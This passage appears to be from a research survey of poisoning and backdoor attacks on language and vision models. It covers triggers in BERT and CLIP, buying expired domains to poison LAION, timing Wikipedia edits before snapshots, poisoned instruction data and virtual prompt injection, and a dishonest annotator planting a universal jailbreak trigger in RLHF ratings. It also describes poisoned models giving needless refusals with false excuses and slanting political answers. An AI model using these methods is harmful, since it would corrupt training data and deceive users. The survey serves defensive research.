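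The attack succeeded 95.0–99.7% of the time on encoders the researchers had trained themselves, and about 99% of the time or more on an encoder from Google and on OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures paired with text. Accuracy on ordinary pictures usually changed by at most one percentage point.

The user in these tests kept the encoder frozen, so the backdoor didn't have to survive retraining of the encoder. Some of the success rates also need to be compared with results from clean encoders. On photographs of house numbers, the target was the most common digit, and classifiers built on clean encoders the researchers trained already predicted that digit for 38–46% of pictures with the trigger.

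The attack's success could depend on the choice of reference image. Of three pictures of trucks, one gave a success rate of 99.7%, while the others gave 11.6% and 0.2% because the user's classifier didn't recognise them as trucks. An attacker who used all three had a success rate of 99.2%.

### What weakens these backdoors

A user who retrains the whole model can also try to weaken a backdoor by taking larger training steps. Kurita and colleagues found that raising the learning rate (the step size) from 0.00002 to 0.00005 cut the success rate of their full attack on film reviews from 100% to 65%. When they also used fewer examples per step, the success rate fell to 50–63%, depending on what data the attacker had. A model that had not been poisoned lost about two percentage points of accuracy under the same settings. The defence was less effective for offensive posts, where the attack still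 worked 82–100% of the time. For spam, training broke down at the higher learning rate.

Fine-tuning on more data also weakens backdoors. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored BERT on between 1,000 and 512,000 product reviews. Most triggers began to weaken at 128,000 reviews, and none was effective at 512,000, but most of the classification datasets the researchers found on Hugging Face had fewer than 100,000 examples. Repeating the same 8,000 reviews 25 times weakened the triggers at first, but then the effect levelled off. These were small models doing classification, so the results don't show whether a backdoor would survive the training that turns a language model into an assistant.

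Shen and colleagues found that whether a trigger word survives fine-tuning depends more on its importance to the task than on how common it is. Kurita and colleagues had expected fine-tuning to overwrite a trigger made from a common word, but "the" appeared 40,124 times in the user's reviews and still worked as a trigger after 1.7 insertions on average. "Great" needed more than 8 insertions and "bad" almost 15, probably because learning to judge reviews had changed how the model handled those words.

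Pruning stopped most targeted attacks in the original *Fine-Pruning* tests, but it worked poorly against these backdoors. Yao and colleagues had to remove a quarter of the face model's neurons before the latent backdoor's success rate began to fall, and accuracy eventually dropped below 11.5%. In BERT, most triggers were unaffected until Shen and colleagues had removed 30% of the neurons, by which point accuracy had fallen from 98% to 89%.

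*Neural Cleanse*, which reconstructs triggers, can't test a public model for a latent backdoor because the model doesn't contain the target class. When Yao and colleagues ran it on the user's finished model, it produced a pattern quite unlike the real trigger. Jia and colleagues tried it on three backdoored classifiers, and it missed the backdoor in all of them. They then trained a detector on 200 clean and 200 backdoored encoders. The detector was right 52% of the time, though they tested it on only six encoders.

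Checksums can expose a tampered copy of a well-known model, but they don't help if the original publisher is dishonest. Kurita and colleagues suggested testing every word in the vocabulary to find rare words that often change the predicted label. The triggers stood out clearly in two of their three tasks but were harder to spot in the spam filter, where the attack was weaker. The method would also miss a trigger made of several words.

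A more recent defence, *Patronus* (2025), looks instead at how triggers change a model's outputs. It plotted BERT's outputs after the attack by Shen and colleagues and found that texts with triggers formed a dense cluster far from ordinary texts, because the attack is designed to push very different texts towards the same output. A defender can therefore search for words that have this effect without knowing what task the model will later perform. An attacker might avoid this cluster by spreading the outputs out, but the trigger would then probably be less reliable.

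## Expired web domains and the placing of poison in scraped data

The publishers of backdoored models controlled the training. An outsider who can only put pictures or text on the web has a harder job, because the poison has to end up in somebody's dataset, and there has to be enough of it to change the model. Most early papers assumed that the attacker could get poison into the dataset and studied only how much was needed.

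### Three captioned pictures in three million

Very little poison turned out to be enough to attack models like CLIP, which learn from captioned pictures scraped from the web. CLIP has two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a caption. Training makes the two lists similar when the picture and caption belong together, and dissimilar otherwise. To classify a picture, the user writes a caption for each possible answer, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and picks the caption whose numbers best match the picture's.

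Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked models trained on captioned pictures by adding copies of one picture with false captions. To make the model classify a certain photograph of a dog as a basketball, for example, the attacker would pair it with captions from the dataset that contain the word "basketball". The attack needs no optimisation, but the captions have to vary. Training can match the picture to a caption by changing the model's representation of either one, and the attacker wants the picture's representation to change. If the same picture comes with several different captions, changing its representation is easier than changing all of theirs.

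In Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3 million pictures, three poisoned picture-caption pairs made the model choose the attacker's answer out of 1,000 possible classes 40% of the time. In a dataset of 15 million, 15 poisoned pairs did so 20% of the time. The test used the same picture as the poison, which made the attack easier, as with the copied face in Chen and colleagues' simplest attack.

A backdoor that works on any picture took more poisoned pictures. Stamping a small patch on 300 pictures, or 0.01% of the Conceptual Captions dataset, made the attack succeed half the time. When Carlini and Terzis kept the 300 poisoned pictures but varied the dataset's size from 50,000 to 3 million, the backdoor's strength barely changed. With only 75 poisoned pictures, it weakened once the dataset had more than a million pictures. Larger networks were easier to attack. A network with 1 million parameters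 never learned the backdoor, while one with 30 million learned it every time.

This attacker could write the captions as well as supply the pictures, and later work on defending CLIP assumes the same. Most of the attacks in *CleanCLIP* (2023) put a trigger on 1,500 pictures from Conceptual Captions and replace their captions. *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) takes its false captions from the training data, as Carlini and Terzis did. *CleanCLIP* also had to assume that its copy of the dataset, downloaded in January 2022, was clean, but by the time the paper came out there was evidence that it might not have been.

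### Buying an address on the list

That evidence came from Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), who examined how an outsider could get the pictures into a dataset in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. LAION-400M, a popular collection of 400 million captioned pictures, is distributed as a list of web addresses with captions, because distributing the pictures themselves would be expensive and could raise copyright and privacy problems. Anyone who wants the data has to download each picture from its address, perhaps years after the list came out.

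The list doesn't change, but the websites do. If the owner of a site stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put a different picture at the same address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who made the dataset and the people who download it later see different content. They checked which domains had expired by August 2022 and what it would cost to buy them:

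| Dataset | Released | Pictures on expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |

Older lists tend to contain more expired domains, but a new list can contain them too. The researchers checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that $1,000 would buy enough expired domains to control 0.1% of it. Collecting the addresses had taken nearly a year, and some of the domains had expired in that time.

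For less than $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. The attack works only if people are still downloading the listed pictures, so the researchers bought six domains from each dataset and recorded the requests. To exclude search engines and other general crawlers, they counted a download only if one IP address requested at least 90% of the pictures they controlled and made few unrelated requests. They still counted more than 800 downloads in six months. The attack would not have affected anyone who had downloaded the pictures before the domains changed hands.

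The new owner of a domain can change the picture but not the caption, which is part of the list. Carlini and colleagues got round this by choosing addresses whose captions already contained the word they wanted. They replaced those pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP model on the result. The copy contained 20 attacks, each using 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset. Ten of the attacks were meant to make the model mistake a picture for an unrelated object, and six worked. The other ten were meant to make the safety filter of an image generator, Stable Diffusion, reject a harmless picture as unsafe, and nine worked.

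The tests that produced these success rates needed pictures with particular captions and allowed up to $1,000 for each set of ten attacks, unlike the $60 attack, which buys the cheapest pictures whatever their captions say. A single person could still easily afford the larger sum.

The researchers didn't poison any public dataset. Their domains answered every request for a picture with a "not found" error, and each home page explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner. They also checked whether someone else had already used the method, by searching for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. They found one in Conceptual Captions, but it belonged to a domain speculator and displayed adverts. They found none in LAION-400M, but their search there was less thorough. About 183 million of its pictures had changed since its release, and the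 researchers inspected only a few thousand domains, so they could have missed a small attack.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Developers who train on Wikipedia use official snapshots of the whole encyclopedia because its rules forbid crawling the live site. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but if the snapshot process copies an article before they do, the false text stays in that snapshot permanently.

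English Wikipedia makes a snapshot twice a month. The process takes nearly a day and goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can use earlier snapshots to predict when it will reach a given article. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict the time to within about half an hour. They call an edit timed this way frontrunning.

The researchers estimated how often the attack would work without making any edits themselves. They used 18 months of edit records to measure how long volunteers took to undo unwanted changes. About 32% of those changes lasted more than an hour.

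Suppose the records show only that the snapshot reaches an article some time between 14:00 and 14:50. If the attacker edits the article at 13:50, the false text must last an hour to be certain of being captured, and it has a 32% chance of lasting that long. An edit at 14:10 counts as a failure because the snapshot may already have passed, though it might not arrive until 14:40. Carlini and colleagues chose the best moment for the edits and found an average success rate of 6.5% across all articles.

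The 6.5% figure means that an attacker has roughly a 1 in 15 chance of poisoning a single Wikipedia article in a given snapshot. That estimate is probably too low because the counting was cautious, and an attacker who fails could try again with a later snapshot. Poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would require editing every article without triggering a ban or a limit on the number of edits.

Of the 35 other language editions the researchers studied, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, mostly because smaller editions have shorter and more predictable snapshots. Developers of models for those languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia because they have less other text.

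### Why the fixes are optional

A dataset's maintainers can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a checksum for each picture. The download program then discards any picture that doesn't match its checksum. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions, began to publish checksums. The researchers also added checksum verification as an option in img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains.

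Users may not want to turn on checksum verification, because a checksum changes even if a website only resizes a picture. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly, so requiring a match would discard more than 60% of the available data. A looser comparison would keep more pictures, but an attacker could design poisoned ones to pass it.

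For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order over 24 hours, or holding each snapshot back for a day to include trusted moderators' corrections. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report any change to the snapshots.

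The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it exposes no new flaw in security methods. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset released in the past decade lacked these checks, and that three more had come out without checksums since they first published their findings. The reviewers' objection bears on the attack's originality, but it doesn't make the data safer to train on.

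### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open dataset for training language models. Most of the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Attackers have no advance list of the pages that will reach a training set, and developers filter the archive heavily before they use it.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, considered an attacker who uses software to post comments on many ordinary websites. They introduced a method called HALFLIFE, which estimates how likely the planted text is to reach the final dataset. It multiplies the chance that a page has comments, the chance that a comment survives when the developer converts the page to plain text, and the chance that the page then passes the developer's filters. For a million pages from Common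 Crawl, their estimates work out as follows:

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Planted comment survives conversion to text | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes basic rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the filter for English | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The end result, 0.13%, is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that 250 documents were enough for a backdoor. An attacker choosing pages at random would have to try about 190,000 to get that many into the dataset, and most attempts would fail because the page had no comments.

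Graf and colleagues replaced real comments in archived pages with their own text, rather than posting anything on live websites, and ran the pages through the public tools used for Dolma 3. They also planted a comment on a private copy of WordPress, the most common platform for comments, and confirmed that it appeared in the extracted text.

The first stage probably overstates how easy the attack is, because it counts every page with comments as open to the attacker. In a separate count, only 23% of such pages let people comment without an account. An attacker restricted to those pages would have an inclusion rate of about 0.03%, before allowing for spam filters and moderators. But an attacker who chose well-written English pages might do better than these averages.

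Some ways of placing poison in scraped data, such as putting it in adverts, fail completely. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text adverts, because the archive saves each page before its adverts load. When they loaded 10,000 pages fully, most adverts were in separate frames that text extraction doesn't read.

Developers may also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. In the researchers' tests, this removed almost all the poison made of random characters. A trigger string survived in only 6.7% of documents, but claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore defends better against backdoors than against ordinary propaganda.

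The researchers also trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing such claims, for example that Boeing is better than Airbus. When the claims made up 0.001% of the tokens, the largest model preferred the promoted brand in 63.7% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Instruction tuning reduced the difference to 2.3 percentage points. This dose, the lowest tested, was about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length used. The 250-document figure comes from a different attack, and this experiment doesn't show that 250 comments could change which company a model prefers.

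### Incidents and campaigns

People who report that a chatbot has been poisoned often confuse training with retrieval. Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question and add the pages they find to the model's input. A false page can affect an answer this way within hours, but the model's parameters stay the same, and the effect ends when the search no longer returns the page. Text in the training data has no effect until a developer trains a model on it, but the effect can then continue after the page is gone.

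Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours. Despite the title, the chatbots almost certainly retrieved the page when answering rather than learning the claim in training, because a developer could hardly have collected the page, trained a model on it and released it within a day.

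AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group, created in January 2026, that had 46,000 followers by August and encourages people to post false stories for AI companies to collect. It reports that such groups once got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into the AI summary of the search engine DuckDuckGo. The summary probably drew on pages found at the time of the search, so the incident shows that false posts can introduce errors into a search summary, but not that they changed a model.

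Other campaigns are more clearly aimed at training. In January 2026, Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a project that tries to get AI companies' web crawlers to collect damaging data. According to an anonymous source quoted by The Register, a technology news site, the project's members work for major American AI companies. Futurism said the project could in theory threaten the industry if it grew large enough, but gave no example of a damaged model.

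Some artists use a program called Nightshade to make small changes to their pictures before posting them online. According to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, the changes make the pictures harder for AI systems to learn from, while people see almost no difference. The article reports no measured effect on a commercial model. It says that AI companies filter and review their data, and suggests that specialised systems in hospitals or banks may be easier targets because they often use narrower datasets with fewer security checks.

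In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a report for an Israeli security institute, Hershkovitz (2026) argues that poisoning is no longer hypothetical and describes four cases. The clearest example of real people changing a deployed system is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, in 2016. But Tay's users sent messages straight to the chatbot, so the case provides little evidence about whether an outsider could get text past the filters of a web-scale dataset.

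Two of the other cases were research. One is a 2018 study of poisoned data on doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug. The other is listed as attacks on Wikipedia and LAION in 2023, but it appears to be the work of Carlini and colleagues, who edited no Wikipedia articles and altered only their own copy of LAION.

The fourth case is the Pravda network, a Russian-linked operation that spreads manipulated content online, including in several language editions of Wikipedia. Hershkovitz says this material may later enter the training data of language models or reach users through retrieval. Both are plausible, and retrieval needs only a search engine that returns the pages. To show that the material had entered a model's training data, researchers would have to find the false claims in the model's answers with web search switched off, then rule out other sources for them. The best test would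 compare the model with one trained on the same data without the network's pages, but usually only the developer could run it.

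## Poisoned instructions and preference ratings in chat models

Instruction tuning, which teaches a pre-trained language model to follow requests, takes far less data than pre-training. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) notes that some projects got good results from around 10,000 conversations, whereas pre-training often involves trillions of tokens. A few hundred poisoned examples can therefore make up several per cent of an instruction dataset, though they would be a tiny part of a web archive.

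Instruction tuning also lets poison spread between tasks. A backdoor in a spam filter affects only spam filtering, but an instruction-tuned model can classify an email, translate it, summarise it and answer questions about it. It can often do tasks that weren't in its training data, because it generalises from the ones that were. If an attacker poisons a phrase in a few tasks, that phrase may therefore affect the model's output in other tasks too.

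### A phrase that always sounds positive

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model treat any text containing a chosen phrase as positive. An attacker might choose a politician's name, so that a model sorting political posts would count every mention as favourable. The researchers mostly used "James Bond" as a stand-in. They assumed the attacker could add training examples but couldn't see the victim's model.

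The obvious poison is a negative review that contains the phrase and has the label "positive". To find out which reviews would work best, Wan and colleagues considered a much simpler classifier. It gives every word or phrase a weight, adds up the weights in a text to get a score z, and answers "positive" if z is above zero. When it trains on a text labelled "positive", the weight of the attacker's phrase rises in proportion to

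n / (1 + e^z)

where n is the number of times the phrase appears. A review that scores 2 and contains the phrase once gives 0.12. A review that scores −2 and contains it three times gives 2.64, so it moves the weight 22 times as far. The best poison therefore repeats the phrase and looks very negative to the classifier.

Wan and colleagues used this rule to choose poison for large language models. They took existing datasets, replaced people's names with the phrase, and asked an instruction-tuned model of their own how likely each text was to be positive. They ranked the texts by

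(number of times the phrase appears) − (probability that the text is positive)

after rescaling both numbers to run from 0 to 1. For the mislabelled version of the attack, they took strongly negative texts and changed the label to "positive". For the clean-label version, they searched only among texts already labelled "positive" and removed by hand those whose label was wrong. That often left mildly positive texts.

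The researchers attacked versions of the language model T5 with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 500 examples from each of ten datasets, half about sentiment and half about abusive language, and poisoned five of the ten. They then inserted "James Bond" into negative texts from 13 other datasets, which included product reviews, tweets and hate speech.

With 100 mislabelled examples, the 3-billion-parameter model classified 92.8% of these negative texts as positive, and its accuracy on ordinary texts didn't change. With 100 correctly labelled examples the rate was 55.6%, and with 400 of them it was 77.6%. The attack also worked with the phrase "this talentless actor", which the model learned to treat as praise.

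The 100 poisoned examples made up about 2% of a training set of about 5,000. The ranking rule didn't always help. When the researchers picked 100 mislabelled examples at random instead, the attack worked better on the unseen sentiment datasets (83.8%, against 69.2% with the rule) but much worse on the abusive-language ones (37.7%, against 70.7%). The rule mainly helped the poison affect more kinds of task. Both figures for the rule are well below 92.8%, perhaps because results varied between training runs.

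### Making every task fail

Wan and colleagues also tried to make a model fail at any task when the phrase appeared. They trained on 756 tasks and tested on 119 others. Each poisoned example was an ordinary question or text with the phrase inserted, and its answer was the phrase alone. The trained model often produced fragments averaging two characters instead of repeating the phrase. The correct answers averaged 28 characters.

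Inserting the phrase lowered even an unpoisoned model's scores by 8.1 points, partly because the reference answers no longer matched the altered texts. The damage beyond that depended on how many tasks the attacker had poisoned. The researchers kept the number of poisoned examples at 756 and spread them over different numbers of tasks:

- With 2 tasks, scores fell by 10.6 points, hardly more than without poison.
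- With 18 tasks, they fell by anything from 8.0 to 43.5 points, depending on the training run.
- With 36 tasks, they fell by 42.9 to 46.0 points.

An attacker who can poison only one or two of the datasets a developer combines may therefore achieve little, even with hundreds of examples.

Larger models were easier to fool with the positive phrase. The 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many mistakes as the 770-million-parameter one. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* calls this a new concern about the trend towards larger models. But when the goal was to break every task, the largest model lost the least, 25.0 points compared with 36.9 for the smallest.

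One of the two kinds of defence the researchers tried against the positive phrase was to delete examples with a high loss, because poison chosen to look wrong to one model tends to have a high loss in another. They trained a model for two epochs (passes through the data) and deleted the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss, which removed half of the poison. After retraining, the attack's success rate was 35.2%, and ordinary accuracy was 3.0% lower. This filtering works better early in training, because a model trained for six epochs has already learned the poison. Removing half of it at that point would have meant deleting 53.2% of the data.

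The other defence was to train for two epochs instead of ten, which cut the attack's success rate from 92.8% to 21.4% but also lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.5%. A developer would have to accept that loss without knowing whether the data contained any poison.

### Instructions as triggers

Instruction datasets often combine many texts with task descriptions written by crowd workers, such as a request to say whether a film review is positive. In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) changed only the descriptions, not the texts or their labels. If examples with the same answer get the same new description, the model learns to give that answer whenever it sees the description, regardless of the text.

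Xu and colleagues showed ChatGPT six examples with reversed labels and asked it to write the instruction that would most plausibly explain them. They tested the attack on Flan-T5 models with four classification datasets. It succeeded 95.4% of the time on average, compared with 46.0% for the best of five methods that altered the texts instead. Accuracy without the trigger hardly changed.

The instruction's wording had to differ clearly from the original. Replacing one word with a synonym worked only 12.4% of the time, while using an irrelevant instruction worked 80.4% of the time. However, a person reading the data would be more likely to notice an irrelevant instruction.

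The backdoor spread to other tasks, as in Wan's experiments. Models poisoned on one dataset also gave the attacker's answer on 15 datasets they had not been trained on. Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned poisoned models on other datasets and reported that this did not significantly weaken the backdoor. In eight of the twelve dataset combinations, the trigger still worked at least 97% of the time. But the film-review backdoor's success rate fell from 99.3% to 78.9% after further training on a hate-speech dataset.

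Earlier preference training and correct examples in the prompt both weakened the attack on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. On film reviews, the trigger worked 96.5% of the time on the version without preference training and 76.3% of the time on the version that had already been through it. Showing the model two correct examples of each answer before the question lowered these rates to 48.6% and 42.2%, respectively.

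The attacker also has to get the poisoned instruction into the model's input. That is easy in a general chatbot, but may be hard in a product where the developer writes the instruction and users supply only the text.

### Poison without a trigger

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* describes AutoPoison, a poisoning method that uses no trigger. The attacker takes an ordinary request, adds a hidden instruction such as "mention this brand", and has a strong language model write the answer. The attacker then saves the answer with the original request, without the hidden instruction. The resulting example reads naturally and still answers the request.

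The researchers poisoned between 1% and 10% of a dataset of 52,000 examples and trained models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. The models mentioned McDonald's more often as the amount of poison increased, and larger models mentioned it more readily. When asked for dinner-party ideas, a poisoned model suggested a McDonald's theme, and it listed McDonald's first among Sweden's most famous companies.

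With a different hidden instruction, the same method trained models to refuse harmless requests and give plausible excuses. One model declined to name the largest US state, with the excuse that it had no access to real-time information. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed in either attack.

A developer could try to catch such poison by having another model rate each training example. GPT-4 rated the poisoned refusals 4.36 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.07 for clean answers. But it rated the poisoned answers with brand names 7.95, so a filter based on these ratings would miss most of them.

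### Virtual prompt injection

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, used a similar method to change a model's answers on one topic only. The model acts as if someone had added an unseen instruction to every request on that topic. The attack has four steps:

1. Choose a topic and a hidden instruction, such as being subtly negative about Joe Biden.
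2. Have a language model write many different requests about the topic.
3. Have a language model answer each request with the hidden instruction added.
4. Pair each answer with the original request and leave the hidden instruction out.

The topic is the trigger, so a user who asks about Biden's health-care plan activates the backdoor without knowing it exists. The attacker doesn't need to do anything once the model is in use.

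Yan and colleagues tested the attack on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 52,000 instruction examples, 520 of which they replaced with poison. These are the shares of answers that were negative:

| Topic | Clean model | After poisoning | Model that wrote the poison, given the instruction openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 44.5% | 44.0% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 32.0% | 34.0% |

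For each topic, the poison had almost the same effect on Alpaca as the open instruction did on the model that wrote the poisoned answers. Using more than 520 poisoned examples made no further difference, probably because some questions, such as which president Biden served under, leave no room for opinion. Far fewer examples also worked. With 52 poisoned examples, 40% of answers about Biden were negative, and with 26 examples, 26% were.

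The researchers suggest that OpenAI was the easiest topic because the model had seen little about it in pre-training, whereas people have argued about abortion for decades. If so, an attacker would find it easier to influence opinions about a new company or a little-known candidate.

Teaching the model to insert a harmless line into every Python program was harder. The attack began to work only with about 260 examples. With 520, the model inserted the line into 39.6% of Python programs. The line also appeared in 3.0% of Java programs.

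Yan and colleagues compared their method with AutoPoison, using the same hidden instructions and 520 examples. AutoPoison made 10.5% of answers about Biden negative and never inserted the line of code. It spreads its poison over ordinary requests, few of which concern the chosen topic, so it was at a disadvantage in this test. The table compares the three designs:

| Design | Trigger | Payload | Poisoned examples | Result |
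|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions as triggers (Xu and colleagues) | A rewritten task description | A label the attacker chose | Dozens, from 1% of the data | 88–99% success on four datasets |
| AutoPoison (*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*) | None | Brand mentions or needless refusals | 520 to 5,200 of 52,000 | More brand mentions as the dose rose |
| Virtual prompt injection (Yan and colleagues) | A topic | Answers that follow an unseen instruction | 26 to 1,040 of 52,000 | Negative answers about Biden rose from 0% to 44.5% with 520 examples |

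The best defence against virtual prompt injection was to have ChatGPT rate the training examples and delete the poor ones. Poisoned answers fit their requests slightly badly because the requests leave out the instruction that shaped the answers. Filtering almost eliminated the effect of the attacks that made answers about Biden and OpenAI more negative, and of the attack on Python code. It worked less well against attacks meant to produce praise for Biden or to slant answers about abortion in either direction. Asking the trained model to avoid bias did little to reduce slanted opinions.

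### Ten poisoned examples among a thousand

These experiments used different models and goals, so their success rates are hard to compare. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, ran more than 200 variants of one attack on 12 models that anyone can download. The models had 2 to 32 billion parameters and came from five families:

- Gemma-2 (2B and 9B)
- Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B
- Mistral-7B
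- Yi-1.5-9B
- Qwen-2 (3B, 7B, 14B and 32B) and Qwen-3 (4B and 8B)

The attacker wanted the model to insert a certain year, animal, place or name whenever it did one kind of creative writing, such as composing a poem from a title. The task itself was the trigger. Sun and colleagues added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 ordinary ones from 20 other tasks.

In the main comparison, the attack succeeded 38.8% of the time on average. For 11 of the 12 models, at least one variant succeeded more than 70% of the time, and the highest rate was 91.5%. An attacker who chose a good variant could therefore do much better than the average.

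Mentioning the word five times in each poisoned example instead of once roughly doubled the success rate. Success fell from 34% for texts of 100 words to 12% for texts of 1,000. Model size had no consistent effect.

Outside the chosen task, the inserted words appeared in 0.47% of answers on average and 6.6% in the worst case. Poisoned models scored about as well as the originals on standard benchmarks.

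The design helped the attacker because the ordinary examples came from other tasks, so every training example of the targeted task was poisoned. A developer whose data included plenty of clean poems would probably be harder to attack.

### How ratings become rewards

After instruction tuning, developers often use preference data, such as people's choices between two of the model's responses. A separate network called a reward model learns from these choices to give any response a score. Its training minimises

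log(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

where r₁ is the score of the response the person chose and r₂ is the score of the other one. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore pushes the chosen response's score above the other's.

The developer then has the chat model answer many prompts, uses the reward model to score the answers, and adjusts the chat model to produce high-scoring answers more often. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People don't have to rate every answer, but a mistake in the reward model can affect answers that nobody has checked.

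### Reversing the ratings

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) considers a dishonest annotator hired to help make a model safer. Annotators write prompts that ask for harmful things and choose the safer response. The dishonest annotator adds a secret word to some of these prompts and, for those, chooses the more harmful response. The aim is a model that obeys any request containing the word but refuses other dangerous requests.

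The researchers simulated the annotator by altering a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, which contains about 42,500 such comparisons. They added the trigger to some prompts and swapped their chosen and rejected responses. A developer couldn't find this poison by looking for harmful prompts, because the dataset is supposed to contain them.

They first trained reward models based on Llama 2 and measured how often these gave the safer response a higher score. The two sizes had 7 billion and 13 billion parameters:

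| Ratings poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Poisoning 0.5% of the ratings, or 212 comparisons, made both reward models score the harmful response above the safe one slightly more than half the time when the trigger was present, which is still close to chance. A complete reversal would take a model from 73% accuracy to 27%, and the smaller model came close to that only when 5% of the ratings were poisoned. Without the trigger, neither model got noticeably worse.

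Rando and Tramèr then used poisoned 7B reward models to train chat models of both sizes. The backdoor appeared in the chat models only when about 5% of the ratings were poisoned, ten times the share that had disrupted the reward model. It was stronger when 10% were poisoned.

### Why the chat model needs more poison

During reinforcement learning, the attacker no longer chooses between responses. The chat model writes its own answers and the reward model scores them, so a harmful answer can earn a high score only if the chat model happens to write one. It has few chances to do so, since the trigger appears in one prompt in 200 with 0.5% poison and one in 20 with 5%. More poison also makes the reward model more confident in its reversed scores, which gives the chat model a clearer signal.

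Two further results fit this explanation. With two passes of reinforcement learning over the data, 3% poison was enough, though the backdoor was weaker than with 5% and one pass. Poisoning only the prompts about murder also worked at 3%, but the trigger then had limited effect on other subjects. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF may be resistant to a few wrong ratings because it already has to cope with annotators who often disagree.

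Reinforcement learning made the backdoor harder to plant, but it also made the backdoor work on a wider range of requests. When the researchers used the same poisoned data only for supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates the chosen responses, the trigger didn't work on unseen prompts and topics.

The experiment assumes that the developer trains the reward model and the chat model on the same prompts. If the developer used new prompts for the chat model, the trigger would probably never appear during reinforcement learning, and the attack would be much less likely to succeed.

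The finished models weren't always convincing either. In several published samples, the models trained with 10% poison replied with only three dots to harmful requests that lacked the trigger. *Competition Report* (2024) describes a later contest to find the triggers in models with this kind of backdoor.

### Preference poisoning across 22 models

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, tested a wider range of models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters:

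- nine Qwen models, from versions 1.5, 2 and 2.5
- four Llama models, from versions 2, 3 and 3.1
- two each from the Gemma-2, OLMo and Yi-1.5 families
- Mistral, Phi-2 and StableLM-2

The main tests used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chat model directly to favour the chosen response over the rejected one, without a separate reward model.

Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of Anthropic's preference data to make models mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration when a user's prompt ended with a trigger, which was a common short question. They used a language model to work the target into the chosen responses, then measured how much more often each poisoned model mentioned its target than a model trained on clean data did.

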